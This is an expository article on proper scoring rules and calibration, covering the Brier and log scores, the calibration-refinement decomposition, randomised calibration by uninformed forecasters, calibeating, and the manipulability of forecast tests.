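# Proper scoring rules and strategic forecasters

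## What does a proper scoring rule guarantee, and on what assumptions?

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 30% chance of rain in Denver tomorrow. A single outcome can rarely prove such a forecast wrong, because a wet day and a dry day are both compatible with 30%. A scoring rule is a formula that turns stated probabilities and outcomes into a grade. People can use this grade to pay forecasters by merit or to learn which ones to listen to. Meteorologists, economists and psychologists all use scoring rules.

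A forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports a probability *r*. The evaluator sees only *r*. A scoring rule is proper if, whatever her belief, reporting *r* = *p* gives her the best expected score. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines the terms this way. A rule that gives the same score for every report is proper but useless, so the strict version is the one that matters in practice.

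Meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Brier (1950) published *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier noted that a forecaster who knows the grading system may find that the forecast with the best grade is not the most useful one. He can then ignore the system, or he can issue the forecast he expects to score best, which Brier called "hedging" or "playing the system". Hedging is tempting because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the score than to work out the weather. The general problem, that a measure stops being a good guide once people target it, is now called Goodhart's law. Brier wanted a grading scheme that would not influence the forecaster in any undesirable way. He thought this was difficult and perhaps impossible in general, but that it looked feasible for forecasts expressed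 as probabilities.

### The Brier score and the price of a misreport

The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is a loss, so lower is better. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The evaluator averages these scores over the whole record of forecasts.

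The proof that this score is proper is short. With probability *p* the event happens and the forecaster loses (1 − *r*)². With probability 1 − *p* it does not, and she loses *r*². Her expected loss is therefore

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p* − 2*pr* + *r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

The last step only adds and subtracts *p*². The first term on the right comes from the uncertainty of the event and does not contain *r*, so her report cannot change it. The second term is zero when she reports her belief and positive otherwise. Honest reporting is therefore her unique best policy, and a misreport increases her expected loss by exactly (*r* − *p*)².

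*Why the Brier Score is a "proper" scoring system* (1986), a note held in the library of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, explains why the score squares the distance between report and outcome. It follows an explanation that Murphy and Epstein gave in 1967. Plain distance gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, even though it looks like the more natural measure. Under absolute error, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. For any belief above one half, this keeps falling as *r* rises to 1. Here are both scores for a forecaster who believes the probability of rain is 70%.

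| Report | Brier loss if it rains | Brier loss if dry | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score her best report is 70%. Under absolute error it is 100%, and it would still be 100% if she believed only 51%. Squaring matters because it changes how the penalty responds when she raises her report *r* slightly. Under absolute error, the increase reduces her penalty if it rains by as much as it adds to her penalty if it stays dry. Since she thinks rain is more likely, each increase lowers her expected penalty, so she goes all the way to 100%. Under the Brier score, the reduction if it rains is proportional to 1 − *r*, and the addition if it stays dry is proportional to *r*. Weighted by her own probabilities,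 the two balance exactly when *r* equals *p*, the probability she gives to rain.

The same arithmetic applies to Brier's example of ten actual rain forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. (Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores ran from 0 to 2; halving them gives the scale used here.) A forecaster with no skill who says 30% every time has an average loss of 0.21. Saying 20% every time gives 0.22, and the difference is (0.2 − 0.3)². Saying "no rain" every time gives 0.30. The actual forecasts averaged 0.095. Brier thought forecasters fool only themselves if they try to beat the system by giving only zeros and ones when their skill does not justify it.

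The guarantee covers only expected scores, so a misreport can beat an honest report on a single question. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70% but reports 90%, then on the seven days in ten when it rains, she scores better than she would have with an honest report. She does worse overall only because her losses on the other three days outweigh those gains. Small misreports barely change the expected score. Reporting 75% instead of 70% worsens it by 0.0025 per question, which is hard to distinguish from luck because the expected gap takes roughly 1,300 such questions to reach even twice its standard error.

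The other widely used scoring rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher log scores are better. The best possible score is 0, for giving 100% to something that happened, and a forecaster who gives 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. I. J. Good proposed the rule for weather forecasts in 1952 and suggested that the British Met Office's funding should vary with its score. The expected log score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope in *r* is *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only at *r* = *p*, so the log score is also strictly proper.

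The Brier and log scores penalize misreports differently. If a forecaster believes 70%, reporting either 50% or 90% raises her expected Brier loss by 0.04. Under the log score, the expected penalties are about 0.08 for reporting 50% and 0.15 for reporting 90%, so exaggeration is worse. The difference between the rules grows near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who believes 99% and reports 99.9% raises her expected Brier loss by less than 0.0001, but lowers her expected log score by 0.014. This gives an evaluator who cares about rare disasters a reason to prefer the log score, and one who doesn't want a single blunder to outweigh a long record a reason to prefer the Brier score. The best report is the same under both rules. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) treats this as the central argument for proper scores: the probability a forecaster assigns should not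 depend on the reward system she faces.

### Why convexity gives honesty

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, including the Brier and log scores, and each corresponds to a convex function of the forecast, a curve that bends upward like a bowl. This is easier to picture when higher scores are better, so we put a minus sign in front of the Brier score.

On a graph of a forecaster's expected score against her belief *p*, each possible report gives a straight line. A report of 70%, for example, scores −0.49 if the event fails to happen and −0.09 if it happens, so its line runs from −0.49 at *p* = 0 to −0.09 at *p* = 1. A forecaster with belief *p* will choose the report whose line is highest at *p*, and the rule is proper if that report is always *p* itself. An honest forecaster's expected score then follows the upper edge of the lines, which is a convex curve because the upper edge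 of a set of straight lines can only bend upward.

It also works in the other direction, which gives a recipe for making proper scores. Start from any smooth convex curve *G*. When the forecaster reports *r*, draw the tangent to the curve at *r*. Pay her the height of that tangent at the right edge if the event happens, and its height at the left edge if it does not:

score if the event happens = *G*(*r*) + (1 − *r*)*G*′(*r*)

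score if it does not = *G*(*r*) − *rG*′(*r*).

Her expected score is then the height of the tangent above her true belief *p*. If she reports *p*, that is the height of the curve itself. A bowl-shaped curve never falls below its tangents, so no other report can give her a higher expected score. A misreport lowers her expected score by the gap at *p* between the curve and the tangent for her report. If the curve has a straight stretch, several reports share one tangent, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

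Taking *G*(*p*) = −*p*(1 − *p*) in this recipe gives the Brier score, and the gap is (*r* − *p*)². Taking *G*(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) gives the log score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a more general construction, which covers continuous quantities as well as yes-or-no events and has both scores as special cases. Absolute error is not proper, because its lines all cross at a single point in the middle of the graph, so only the two outermost lines, for the reports 0% and 100%, are ever above all the others.

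John McCarthy proved the general result in 1956 for events with finitely many outcomes. Hendrickson and Buehler extended it to continuous quantities in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery completed it in 2007, according to the history in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Also in 1971, Savage used proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability, because if a person does best by stating what she believes, her report reveals a belief that nobody could otherwise observe.

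Convexity also implies that better information can never lower an honest forecaster's expected score. This was the consequence that interested McCarthy, whose paper was titled *Measures of the Value of Information*. Suppose a forecaster would say 50% today, but by studying the charts she could learn whether the chance of rain is really 90% or 10%, each equally likely. Studying them would cut her expected Brier loss from 0.25 to 0.09, but that gain may not be enough to justify the work. A proper score therefore secures an honest report of what she knows, but does not by itself secure the effort of finding out more. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik that he had imagined paying a weatherman, first so that the man would reveal his actual probabilities and then so that he would also run the experiments his client would have wanted. The second aim is much more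 demanding, and the solution amounts to selling the weatherman the client's whole business, together with a fair side bet on the weather.

### Calibration and refinement

Most people judge a forecaster by calibration, or whether events happen as often as the forecaster says, before they look at expected scores. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, for every probability the forecaster uses, the long-run share of those events that occur matches it. For example, 30% of the events given a 30% chance should occur. Brier reported 85 rain forecasts that fell well short of this. It rained only half of the time when the forecaster had given rain a chance of 80% or more, and 29% of the time when the forecast was between 40% and 59%. Higher forecasts did go with more rain, but the probabilities were too high.

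Calibration is one part of the Brier score, and the split between the parts comes from algebra that has already appeared. Sort the days into groups, or bins, so that all days with the same forecast are together. Within a bin, the average Brier loss equals the variance of the weather in that bin plus the squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency. This is the formula *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)² again, with the observed frequency in place of the belief. Averaging over all days gives

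Brier score = refinement score + calibration score.

The calibration score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and how often the event happened. It is one example of a calibration measure, which is a number that measures how far a record of forecasts is from being calibrated. The refinement score is the average variance of outcomes within the bins, and it is low when the forecaster has grouped days with similar outcomes. Lower is better for both scores.

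Foster and Hart (2022) use a simple case in *Calibeating* to show how much the two can differ. Suppose it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster has noticed the pattern and says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. A third has also noticed the pattern but is timid, and says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days.

| Forecast on odd days (rain) | Forecast on even days (dry) | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
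|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The first two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated (the second after any even number of days), although the first knows whether it will rain tomorrow and the second knows only that it rains half of the time. The third is badly calibrated but still far more useful than the second, because a listener who knew her habits could read "75%" as "certain" and lose no information. Anyone with the record can correct this kind of miscalibration in hindsight by replacing each bin's label with the frequency of rain in that bin. If it rained on 40% of the days that a forecaster called 70%, relabelling them 40% reduces the average loss on those days by 0.09. Relabelling can't help the forecaster who says 50% every day, because his single bin mixes the wet days with the dry ones.

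Brier remarked that good agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies is not enough to show that forecasts are useful, since one must also know how often the forecaster gives probabilities near 0 or 1. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain will appear well calibrated. Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone.

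### The missing pass mark

That advice is hard to apply because nobody can say what a good Brier score is. Even an honest forecaster who knows the true probability *p* of an event has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.09 for an event with a probability of 90%. Foster and Hart give a weather example. Suppose that rain very probably lasts exactly two days, so that a first wet day after a dry one is followed by a second with a probability of 90%, and two wet days are followed by a dry one with the same probability. A forecaster who spots this pattern has an expected score of 0.09 in both cases, and no further insight into that weather would improve it.

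An evaluator who sees only the scores cannot tell how much of a loss is due to the forecaster's error. A forecaster who says 70% about events that are really 99% likely is badly wrong, but her average loss is about 0.094. That is nearly the same as the loss of someone who correctly says 90% about events that are 90% likely, and who could not improve. To tell the two apart, the evaluator would need the true probabilities, which would make the forecaster unnecessary.

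When two forecasters answer the same questions, the term *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both and drops out of the difference between their scores. Over enough questions, the forecaster whose reports are closer to the true probabilities will therefore have the better score. This means a proper score can be used to rank forecasters, but not to establish that any one of them is an expert.

Meteorologists have tried to build the missing benchmark into the score. One approach is equitability, which requires all forecasts made without skill, such as the same number every day, to earn the same expected score. That score then marks the level of ignorance. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that, for a wide class of measures, equitability is incompatible with propriety. In Brier's ten forecasts, for example, always saying 30% beat always saying 20%. A strictly proper score must reward an unskilled forecaster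 for knowing the long-run frequency, which an equitable score must not do. Another common approach is the skill score, which expresses a forecaster's Brier score as a percentage improvement on some reference forecast. It is easier to read, but the division makes the score no longer strictly proper. Murphy showed in 1973 that strict propriety is restored only in the limit of a large number of forecasts.

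Unlike the Brier score, a calibration score has the same ideal value, zero, whether the events are coin tosses or sunrises. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities and reports them will get close to zero in the long run, whatever those probabilities are. Dawid proved a related theorem that does not assume true probabilities exist. If a forecaster is coherent, meaning that her beliefs obey the laws of probability and she updates them on what she has seen, she must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. She must also be certain of this for any selection of days made along the way, as long as each day is chosen before its weather is known. Dawid saw this as an embarrassment for the theory of coherence, since no sensible forecaster is so sure of herself. But it helps evaluators, because an honest forecaster can hardly object to a test she is certain of passing. This is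 a large part of why evaluators use calibration tests, even though Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the weather.

### What the proof takes for granted

Propriety is a theorem, so it holds whenever its assumptions are met. But those assumptions are restrictive, and each corresponds to a step in the algebra above.

The proof assumes that the forecaster wants to minimise her expected loss, which may not be true. Suppose the evaluator pays her one unit of money minus her Brier loss, and she is risk-averse, so that her utility is the square root of the payment. If she believes the event has a 70% probability, her best report is about 65%, because reporting a probability closer to 50% narrows the gap between her payments in the two outcomes. A forecaster who cares only about coming first, or about staying above a threshold,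 departs even further from the proof's assumption.

The guarantee also requires that the forecaster's loss depend only on her own report and the outcome. A league table breaks this condition, and so does any arrangement that lets forecasters pool their rewards.

The questions must be fixed in advance. A forecaster who knows the exact probabilities has an average loss of 0.25 on coin tosses and 0.09 on events that are 90% likely. If she may pick her questions, she can therefore cut her average loss by nearly two thirds without knowing anything more. Her reports would still be honest, but the average would no longer measure what the evaluator took it to measure.

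The guarantee assumes that the forecaster has no other stake in the matter. If a client will hire her only when the danger looks serious, she cares about more than her score. Shading her forecast by five percentage points worsens her expected score by only 0.0025, so even a very small outside benefit could outweigh the penalty.

Last, the forecaster must not be able to affect the event. The proof compares different reports while holding *p* constant, which is valid only if the report doesn't change *p*. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, writing that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (quoted by Boeken and colleagues), where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Most work since then has assumed the same. The assumption fails if, for example, a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads a government to impose social distancing, because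 *p* then depends on the report.

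## How can a forecaster who knows nothing pass a calibration test?

A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can't guarantee calibration with a rule that turns the record so far into a probability of rain for tomorrow. In 1985 Oakes and Dawid each showed that every such rule fails in some climate. The rule fails if rain falls on exactly those days when the rule gives a probability below 50%. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows this by sorting the days into those with a forecast below 50%, when it always rains, and the rest, when it never does. Every forecast is therefore at least 50 percentage points away from the frequency of rain on the days that share it. Saying 50% every day doesn't help, because then every day is dry.

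This can happen even if nobody reads the forecasts and reacts to them. Because the rule is fixed, anyone who knows it can work out in advance the weather that defeats it. They compute the first forecast, pick the weather that contradicts it, feed that weather into the rule to get the second forecast, and so on. The result is an ordinary list of wet and dry days. Every rule has such a list, including the rule of a coherent forecaster. By Dawid's theorem she is certain that she will be calibrated, because she gives the list that defeats her a probability of zero.

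### Choosing the forecast by lot

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, found that a forecaster can escape this trap by randomising. For any margin above zero, some randomised procedure eventually keeps its expected calibration error within that margin on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. This error is the average absolute gap between a forecast and the frequency of rain on the days given that forecast. The previous section's calibration score squares those gaps, but the two measures go to zero together. Hart (2023), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that Foster and Vohra had written up the result by 1991, and that many journals rejected it without review on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

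The theorem depends on what each player knows when moving. Hart describes the problem as a game against a "rainmaker", an imaginary opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster look as bad as possible. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, spell out the order of moves. Each day the forecaster settles on some possible forecasts and the odds of announcing each, such as 70% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. The rainmaker sees these odds and chooses the weather, or a probability of rain. The forecaster then draws her forecast using those odds. The rainmaker may therefore know her method, the whole history of weather and forecasts, and today's odds, but he must not know today's draw. If he knew the draw, he could go back to making it rain exactly when the forecast is below one half.

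The forecaster can pass while keeping very little secret. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method that randomises only between two neighbouring values, such as 61% and 62%, so the draw hides at most the last digit of the forecast. Weather doesn't respond to forecasts, so the need for secrecy is no problem for a weather forecaster, but it is a problem when people hear the forecast and then decide what happens.

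Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, offer a weaker standard for that case. Ordinary calibration counts days with a forecast of 69.9% separately from days with a forecast of 70%. Under what they call continuous calibration, nearby forecasts share bins, and a forecast's weight in each bin changes smoothly with its value. Suppose again that it rains exactly when the forecast is below one half. The forecaster can stay close to 50%, sometimes slightly below and sometimes slightly above, and the shared bins will mix her wet days with her dry ones. Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can always meet this standard without randomising, even if the rainmaker hears each forecast before he chooses the weather. The computation is harder, though, because each day she has to solve a type of problem that, in general, probably has no fast solution.

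### Hart's proof

Hart found a short proof of the theorem in 1995. He fixed the number of days, *T*, and let the forecaster use only *N* evenly spaced values, which for *N* = 10 are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. Each player then has a finite number of complete plans, each specifying what to do after every possible past. The forecaster wants the calibration error at the end to be small, and the rainmaker wants it to be large.

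Suppose for now that she knows his plan, which may involve coin tosses of his own. Each morning she works out the probability of rain that his plan implies, given what has happened so far, and announces the nearest permitted value. Her forecasts will then be off only because of rounding and luck. Rounding contributes at most 1/(2*N*). Luck makes the number of wet days among, say, the *n* days on which she says 65% differ from the sum of their true probabilities. Each day's contribution to this difference has an average of zero and a variance of at most 1/4, and the contributions are uncorrelated, so their total is typically no more than ½√*n*. This bound adds up to the most when the *T* days are spread evenly over the *N* values. It is then ½√(*T*/*N*) for each value and ½√(*NT*) for all of them, which is ½√(*N*/*T*) per day. When *T* = *N*³, this comes to another 1/(2*N*), so her expected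 error is at most 1/*N*. With ten permitted values, 1,000 days are enough to bring the expected error down to ten percentage points. Getting it down to one point in this way takes a hundred values and a million days.

This result is unsurprising so far, because the forecaster knew the probabilities. The last step removes that assumption by using the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 for finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If both players may randomise, it makes no difference which of them reveals a randomised plan first. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player who knows the odds with which her opponent plays each move can always find a reply that at least breaks even on average. She can also break even without knowing those odds, by playing each move a third of the time. Similarly, the forecaster can keep her expected error to 1/*N* against any plan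 she knows, so by the theorem she also has a single randomised plan that keeps it to 1/*N* against all of them.

Hart points out that this inference is usually a fallacy. For example, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The inference is valid here only because there are finitely many plans and the players can randomise. Without randomisation, the forecaster still has a good reply to each of her opponent's plans if she knows which one she faces, but Oakes and Dawid's example shows that no single plan of hers is good against all of them.

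An informed forecaster who honestly rounds the true probabilities can guarantee an expected calibration error of 1/*N* after *N*³ days in any climate. The proof shows that an uninformed forecaster can guarantee the same. An evaluator therefore cannot set a threshold for expected calibration error that informed forecasters can meet in every climate and uninformed ones cannot.

But the proof shows only that a good plan exists. It doesn't describe one, so the forecaster can't use it to choose tomorrow's forecast. Searching for a plan directly is hopeless because a plan has to cover every possible weather history, and 1,000 days of weather can turn out in about 10^301 ways.

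### Making up for past errors

There are also explicit methods, and the simplest needs only a short table. It comes from Foster and Hart, who call the idea forecast hedging. The permitted forecasts are 0, 1/*N*, 2/*N* and so on up to 1. For each of them the forecaster keeps a running error, which is the frequency of rain on the days when she used that value, minus the value itself. A positive error means that it rained more often than she said. A value that she has not used yet has an error of zero. Each day she follows two instructions:

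- If some value has an error of zero, announce it.
- Otherwise, find two neighbouring values where the lower one has a positive error and the upper one has a negative error. Draw one of the two, with odds that make the expected error zero.

Such a pair always exists. The frequency of rain cannot be below 0% or above 100%, so if no error is zero, the error at 0% must be positive and the error at 100% must be negative. The sign therefore switches from positive to negative somewhere in between. If the errors just below and above the switch are *e*₁ and *e*₂, she announces the lower value with probability |*e*₂|/(|*e*₁| + |*e*₂|).

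The table shows the errors at the start of each day for six days, using the coarsest useful grid of 0%, 50% and 100%. As in the previous section, the weather alternates, with rain on every odd day. When several values have an error of zero, the forecaster picks the lowest.

| Day | Error at 0% | Error at 50% | Error at 100% | Forecast | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | rain |
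| 2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | dry |
| 3 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 100% | rain |
| 4 | +1 | −0.5 | 0 | 100% | dry |
| 5 | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 50% (by lot) | rain |
| 6 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 50% | dry |

On day 5 none of the errors is zero, and the sign changes between 0% and 50%. She says 0% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, because 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 0.5 = 0. In this run the draw gives 50% and it rains, so one of her two 50% days has been wet and the error at 50% returns to zero. After day 6, one of her three 50% days has been wet, an error of −1/6, so on day 7 she says 0% with probability 1/7 and 50% with probability 6/7. Her calibration error at this point is still high, at 0.42. But if the draws keep giving 50%, her early mistakes carry less and less weight, and after a hundred days the error is only 0.025.

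This works whatever the weather. If *c* is the forecast, *e*(*c*) is the running error at that value, and *a* is the weather (1 for rain, 0 for dry), then the day adds a new error of *a* − *c* to the record. The new error offsets past ones if it has the opposite sign to *e*(*c*), so she wants the product *e*(*c*)(*a* − *c*) to be negative, or at least not positive. On a fine grid, the two values she might draw are close together, so *a* − *c* is nearly the same for both. She has chosen the odds to make the expected value of *e*(*c*) zero, so the expected product is also close to zero whether it rains or not, which keeps her errors from building up.

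Foster and Hart show that the expected calibration error is eventually 1/(2*N*) or less, which is one percentage point for a grid with steps of two points. No method on the same grid can guarantee a smaller error, because it might rain with a constant probability halfway between two permitted values. V'yugin finds a similar limit when the test puts all forecasts above one half in one group and the rest in another. If the steps never get smaller, the rainmaker can keep the error in one of the two groups at or above a quarter of a step. A forecaster who wants her error to vanish must therefore keep making her grid finer.

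In *Statistical calibration*, Carvajal (2009) simplified Foster's proof and corrected a slip in his published rule. Carvajal stresses that the forecaster learns nothing about the future from the past and only tries to make up for her own inaccuracies. Foster and Hart suggest calling the method "backcasting" rather than forecasting.

Foster and Hart also suggest that the ease of the trick may help explain why so many public forecasters are well calibrated. The election and sports site FiveThirtyEight, for instance, gave a 10% chance to 107,962 outcomes, and 9% of them happened. Foster and Hart don't claim that such forecasters hedge on purpose, and real knowledge could equally well produce a good calibration plot. They propose checking whether a forecaster's current errors tend to offset her past ones. This is a sensible check because the errors of someone who reports the true probabilities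 average zero whatever her record.

### How fast the error falls

Hart's bound of 1/*N* after *N*³ days means that the error falls at least as fast as *T*^(−1/3), where *T* is the number of days. Researchers often state the total error over all the days instead, which grows no faster than *T*^(2/3). There is also a limit on how fast the error can fall. If the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, even a forecaster who knows this and always says 50% will typically have an error of the order of *T*^(−1/2). Qiao and Valiant proved in 2021 that a clever rainmaker can force a larger error, of the order of *T*^(−0.472). Leaving constants aside, after a million days the upper bound is 0.01, the rainmaker's lower bound is about 0.0015 and the coin's is 0.001.

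The *T*^(2/3) bound stood for decades until Dagan and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, achieved a total calibration error of order *T*^(2/3 − ε) for some constant ε above zero. They studied a simplified version of the problem, a game in which one player picks empty cells in a row and the other fills them with plus and minus signs and may erase some of the earlier ones. The more signs the first player can force to remain, the larger the unavoidable calibration error. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) addresses how to reach the better rate with a practical amount of computation, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026) uses the sign game to look for explicit rates.

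An evaluator would probably allow some tolerance and count only the error beyond, say, one percentage point. Gupta and Ramdas show that this excess then falls as 1/√*T*, and that no method can guarantee a faster rate. They also study a forecaster who may give a narrow range, such as 60% to 62%. The evaluator judges her by whichever end turns out closer to the outcome. This small concession lets an uninformed forecaster reduce the excess as fast as 1/*T* without randomising.

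### What calibration leaves out

The forecaster in the table will eventually be well calibrated, but she forecasts 50% for weather that anyone could predict after watching it for a week. Her Brier score will settle near 0.25, and almost all of that is refinement, because her forecasts don't separate the wet days from the dry ones. The method is no better for a forecaster who does know something, because she would have to ignore her knowledge to follow it.

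This is why Foster and Hart argue for judging experts by the Brier score. Anyone can bring the calibration part of the score down to zero, but lowering the refinement part requires some knowledge of the weather.

Foster and Hart still see a use for calibration. A traveller who lands in a strange city can take a calibrated forecast at face value and carry an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 70%. If the local forecasts are informative but badly calibrated, she first has to find out how often it rains there when the forecast is 70%. Foster and Hart also describe a large online retailer that had used an uncalibrated sales forecast for years, so its buying team had learned to order more than the forecast amount. The company replaced it with a much more accurate forecast that was also calibrated, and lost money until the buyers stopped ordering extra.

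### Calibeating

In hindsight, a forecaster can relabel her bins, as in the previous section, to become calibrated without giving up her expertise. Doing this day by day is harder because she doesn't yet know the final frequencies, and the frequencies so far may still drift.

Foster and Hart found that the same correction also works when it is made as the forecasts arrive. Whenever an expert announces a forecast, a second forecaster looks up the earlier days on which he announced the same value and reports how often it rained on those days. In the long run she beats his Brier score by at least his calibration score, so they call this "calibeating".

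The timid forecaster from the previous section says 75% on wet days and 25% on dry ones. On the first two days the second forecaster has no record to go on, so she repeats what he says. On day 3 he says 75% again. It rained on the only earlier day with that forecast, so she says 100%. On day 4 she says 0% by the same reasoning, and from then on she is always right. Her average loss shrinks towards zero, while his stays at 0.0625.

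The guarantee holds for any weather and any expert, as long as he uses a limited number of different values. The perfect label for a bin is the average over all its days, but on the bin's *i*th day she has only the average of the previous *i* − 1. Foster and Hart show that the missing information adds at most 1/*i* to her loss on that day, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows only logarithmically. If the expert uses *B* different values over *t* days, her Brier score exceeds his refinement score by at most *B*(ln *t* + 1)/*t*. With eleven values, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, this bound is about 0.011 after 10,000 days. The guarantee is weak for short records, since after 1,000 days the bound is still 0.087, which is more than the timid forecaster's whole calibration score.

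Calibeating also complicates the advice to judge experts by the Brier score. The second forecaster knows nothing about the weather, but if she hears the expert's forecast before giving her own, an evaluator who compares Brier scores will rank her above him, even though he did all the sorting of days by their chance of rain. A better Brier score is therefore evidence of expertise only if the forecasters could not copy each other.

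Her corrected forecasts may be miscalibrated, in which case a third forecaster could calibeat her. Foster and Hart solve this problem by combining the correction with randomisation between nearby values. She is then calibrated, and her Brier score is, up to a small margin, no worse than the expert's refinement score. She can do the same with several experts at once if she sorts the days by the combination of forecasts they gave.

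### Other proper scores

These results all concern the Brier score, but an evaluator may prefer a different score. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines which of the results extend to every bounded proper score, which excludes the log score because it has no lower limit. Each bounded proper score splits into its own calibration part and refinement part.

Under any bounded proper score, the calibration part is at most a constant times the square root of the Brier calibration score, so it goes to zero whenever the Brier calibration score does. An uninformed forecaster who passes a calibration test based on the Brier score will therefore also pass the corresponding test for any other bounded proper score.

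Calibeating does not carry over from one proper score to another, as Foster and Hart show with ten days of weather. One forecaster says 20% on five days, one of which is wet, and 80% on the other five, four of which are wet. Another says 50% on six days, half of them wet, and is certain and right on the remaining four. Both are perfectly calibrated. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. But the first does better on the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*r*² + (1 − *r*)²). Stated as a loss, it is 0.1754 for the first and 0.1757 for the second. The difference is tiny but persists if the ten days keep repeating. The ranking of two honest, perfectly calibrated forecasters can therefore depend on which proper score the evaluator uses.

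Foster and Hart offer two main fixes. The simple method of reporting the running frequency still works for every proper score that changes smoothly enough with the forecast, but it fails for some bounded scores that don't change smoothly enough. To cover all bounded scores, the second forecaster has to randomise and keep a separate record for each combination of the expert's forecast and her own.

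The choice of score matters in practice because every decision problem defines its own proper score. Suppose someone always takes the action that would be best if the forecast were true. Her losses then form a proper score, and Foster and Hart prove that its calibration part equals her regret, which is how much less she would have lost if she had responded to each forecast value with the action that was best in hindsight. Even an uninformed forecaster can bring this regret close to zero for every user whose losses are bounded. How much a user gains from an expert's sorting depends on what she has to decide, so two users may reasonably prefer different experts.

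## Can a better test tell an expert from a pretender?

Since calibration is easy to fake, an evaluator might look for a stricter test. Someone who says 50% every day is calibrated if it rains every other day, but the evaluator can catch her by checking odd and even days separately. Foster and Vohra (2011) show in *Calibration* how little this check achieves. If two dry days always alternate with two wet ones, it rains on half of the odd days and half of the even days, so her 50% forecast passes both checks. To catch her, the evaluator has to check the days that follow two dry days, when it always rains.

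Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved in 2003 that adding more checks like this doesn't help the evaluator. For any list of checks, even an infinite one, an uninformed forecaster has a randomised method that is eventually calibrated on all of them, whatever the weather. The list can include every check that a computer program could carry out.

### Every test with a deadline

A test is a rule that turns a record of forecasts and outcomes into a pass or a fail. Foster and Vohra ask that the evaluator reach the verdict after a fixed number of days, and that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities be likely to pass, whatever those probabilities are. A "climate" is a complete set of probabilities, giving the chance of rain on each day after every possible history. A test passes the truth with a probability of 95% if, in every climate, a forecaster who knows the climate and reports it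 honestly has at least a 95% chance of passing. A test is manipulable if an uninformed forecaster has a randomised method that is likely to pass on every possible sequence of wet and dry days.

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that every test with these two properties is manipulable, regardless of what it measures. If informed forecasters have a 95% chance of passing in every climate, an uninformed forecaster can have a 95% chance too, whatever the weather.

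Suppose a test may fail an honest forecaster at most 5% of the time. If the test lasts one day, the evaluator can fail a forecaster when it rains only if she gave rain a chance of 5% or less, and when it stays dry only if she gave rain a chance of 95% or more. Anyone who says 50%, expert or pretender, is therefore certain to pass. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible sequences of weather, and a forecaster who says 50% every day gives them all the same probability. The evaluator can fail her on up to 51 of them, including ten dry days in a row. Saying 50% every day no longer guarantees a pass, so a pretender has to randomise her forecasts.

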